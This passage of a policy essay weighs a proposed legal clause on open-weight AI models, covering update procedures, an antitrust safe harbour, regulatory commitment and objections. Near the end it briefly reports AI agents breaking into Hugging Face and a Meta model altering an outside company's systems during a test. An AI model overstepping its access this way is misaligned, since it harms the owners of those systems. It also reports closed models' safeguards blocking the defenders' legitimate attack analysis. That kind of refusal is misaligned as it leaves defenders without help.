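Several parts of the clause resemble advice that the Institute for Law & AI published in April 2025, in comments on a draft report by Governor Newsom's expert group. Arnold and Bernardo (2025), in *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group*, say that updating may be the most important element of an AI law, because without it the law may soon stop covering what its drafters intended. They name three obstacles: unpredictable changes make it hard for companies to plan, agencies may overreach, and states may lack expertise. They recommend reviews at predictable intervals, set procedures and timelines for updates, a competent, adequately staffed updater,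 and limits on what an update may do. They also want the updater to be able to act quickly between reviews.

They would limit updates partly through a purpose clause, which states what the law is for. Their example would require the regulator to exclude models that it "confidently believes pose little or no material risk" to the public. The illustrative clause uses numbers and proof instead, because a hostile regulator can avoid excluding a model by saying it isn't confident. Adding a purpose clause would still help judges interpret unclear text.

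Arnold and Bernardo suggest a law could generally exempt open-source systems and restrict them only if somebody shows that they materially increase marginal risk in a specific category, that less burdensome restrictions would not be enough, and that the restriction is narrow. This would reassure open-weight developers more than anything in the clause. But the break-even rule weighs against exempting published weights, and the requirement to rule out every lighter restriction resembles the test that the EPA's asbestos ban failed.

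They also suggest exempting models that have been in use for months without contributing to a particular risk. This exemption would come late for an open-weight model, since the main duties apply before release. It would be more useful to count one model's clean record as evidence for exempting the next model of similar capability.

In October 2026, the Manhattan Institute, a conservative think tank, argued in *An American Answer to China’s Open AI Models* that American companies publish weights too irregularly for anyone to plan around, so developers turn to Chinese models. Chinese models accounted for 41 percent of Hugging Face downloads in the year to February 2026, compared with 36.5 percent for American ones.

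The proposal would give AI companies an antitrust safe harbour if they committed to publishing capable open-weight models on a predictable schedule, once each model had passed an independent risk evaluation. The companies want the safe harbour because it would protect them from collusion claims when they cooperate on security. Just Security reports that the law is too unclear for company lawyers to let researchers contact their counterparts at rival firms about security problems.

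This would help the small groups who build on other people's models, which no threshold does. A threshold can make it less risky for a large company to publish its weights, but it cannot require the company to publish them. Companies that choose the trade would also agree to testing before release.

A safe harbour would not replace a coverage rule. A company that doesn't want the safe harbour could publish a dangerous model without any evaluation. The evaluation would also involve discretion, because somebody has to decide what counts as passing, and a hostile or captured evaluator could fail every model. The institute accepts that only a narrow range of models may be strong enough to compete with Chinese ones, safe enough to publish and no threat to the companies' intellectual property. A legislature could adopt both a coverage rule and a safe harbour, and use the tests under (b) and (c)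 for both, so that companies faced only one set of tests.

### Objections

A later legislature can repeal any limit. This is the clause's weakest point under Levy and Spiller's second condition, that the limits must be hard to change. Even so, the research project they led judged that Jamaica made an effective commitment in 1988, when it gave its telephone company 25-year licences that guaranteed a return of 17.5 to 20 percent a year after tax. But Spiller had already warned in 1992, in *Institutions and Regulatory Commitment in Utilities Privatization*, that such generous terms might tempt a future government to renegotiate.

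That is roughly what happened. *Embedding Regulatory Autonomy* (Stirton and Lodge, 2002) recounts that by the late 1990s the government was licensing competitors and arguing in court that the original licences were unconstitutional. At the same time, an American ruling cut the company's earnings on calls from the United States from 57.5 to 19 cents a minute. The company agreed to a new deal in 1999, and a law of 2000 opened the market in phases. The promise lasted about half its term, but the government had to bargain for the change, and the company got a firmer legal position in return.

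A limit that looks like a privilege is more likely to be repealed, so open-weight developers may be safer with a moderate range than with a complete exemption. A promise is also stronger if breaking it costs the government money. *Regulation, institutions, and commitment in the British telecommunications sector* (Spiller and Vogelsang, 1994) attributes Britain's credibility to its courts' tradition of upholding contracts. In *United States v. Winstar* (1996), the US Supreme Court similarly held the government liable for breaking promises to savings banks after Congress changed the law. A statute could turn advance rulings into contracts of this kind, with compensation limited to the cost of training. That would discourage the legislature from breaking them, but taxpayers might have to compensate a company for not publishing a dangerous model.

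A range also invites lobbying over its ends. Large companies with closed models might want the lower end below 10^25 to burden open-weight rivals, while others might press for 5 × 10^25, which would exclude the efficient model. Fixing the ends in the statute doesn't prevent this, but the dispute then happens in public, when the legislature votes, rather than every year in an agency's offices. Because the lower end will be outdated within several years, the legislature could give the agency's power a five-year term, as the EU does, and reconsider the range when it renews the power. If it didn't renew the power, the last threshold would stay in force.

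Temporary powers tend to become permanent, as the order on fentanyl-related drugs did after seven years of extensions. The ban on repeating an order with the same evidence helps, but an agency can usually find new evidence, such as another benchmark result, and a judge would have to decide whether that evidence adds anything. The legislature can also extend an order by passing a law. Developers may dislike the extension, but a public vote is a better safeguard than an official's decision.

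The most serious objection from the safety side is that the floor exempts small developers even when their models are dangerous. At the prices assumed earlier, a run of 2 × 10^25 operations costs about $5 million by mid-2028, so a group far below the $100 million floor could train and publish the efficient model without any duty under the Act. This objection is hard to answer. A legislature could remove the floor for named capabilities only, but small groups would then have to run the tests, and many of them have no access to biologists or secure laboratories. If the agency ran the tests free of charge and within a fixed time, removing the floor for those capabilities would probably be better than the rule in (a), but small developers would lose the only guarantee they can rely on completely.

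Finally, some open-weight advocates reject any duty on release, whatever the procedure, partly for practical reasons. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, Hugging Face asked leading closed models for help in analysing the attack, but their safeguards blocked the requests, according to the Manhattan Institute. Hugging Face's team finished the work with a Chinese open-weight model on its own servers. A law that had delayed that model's release would have hurt the defenders. A wait of even 30 days before publication might also be unconstitutional if courts treated weights like source code. In 1999 a federal appeals panel held that licensing the publication of encryption source code violated freedom of speech, though the court later withdrew the opinion to rehear the case.

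Not every defender of open weights goes this far. Microsoft (2026), in a letter published in August, concedes that open weights carry "real and distinct risks" but argues against prohibiting them, which leaves room for testing. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) proposes tiers of release, with openness depending on demonstrated safety. Meta's closed model Muse Spark 1.1 altered an outside company's systems during a test, and an article in Tech Policy Press argues more bluntly that it makes no sense to let Meta skip the same tests for a newer version because it plans to publish the weights.

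Better procedure can't settle this disagreement. The clause might persuade a developer who would accept a test today but fears what an official will demand in 2030. It offers little to someone who thinks the government should have no say in whether people publish a model. A legislature that wants to impose any duty before release will have to outvote people who hold that view.
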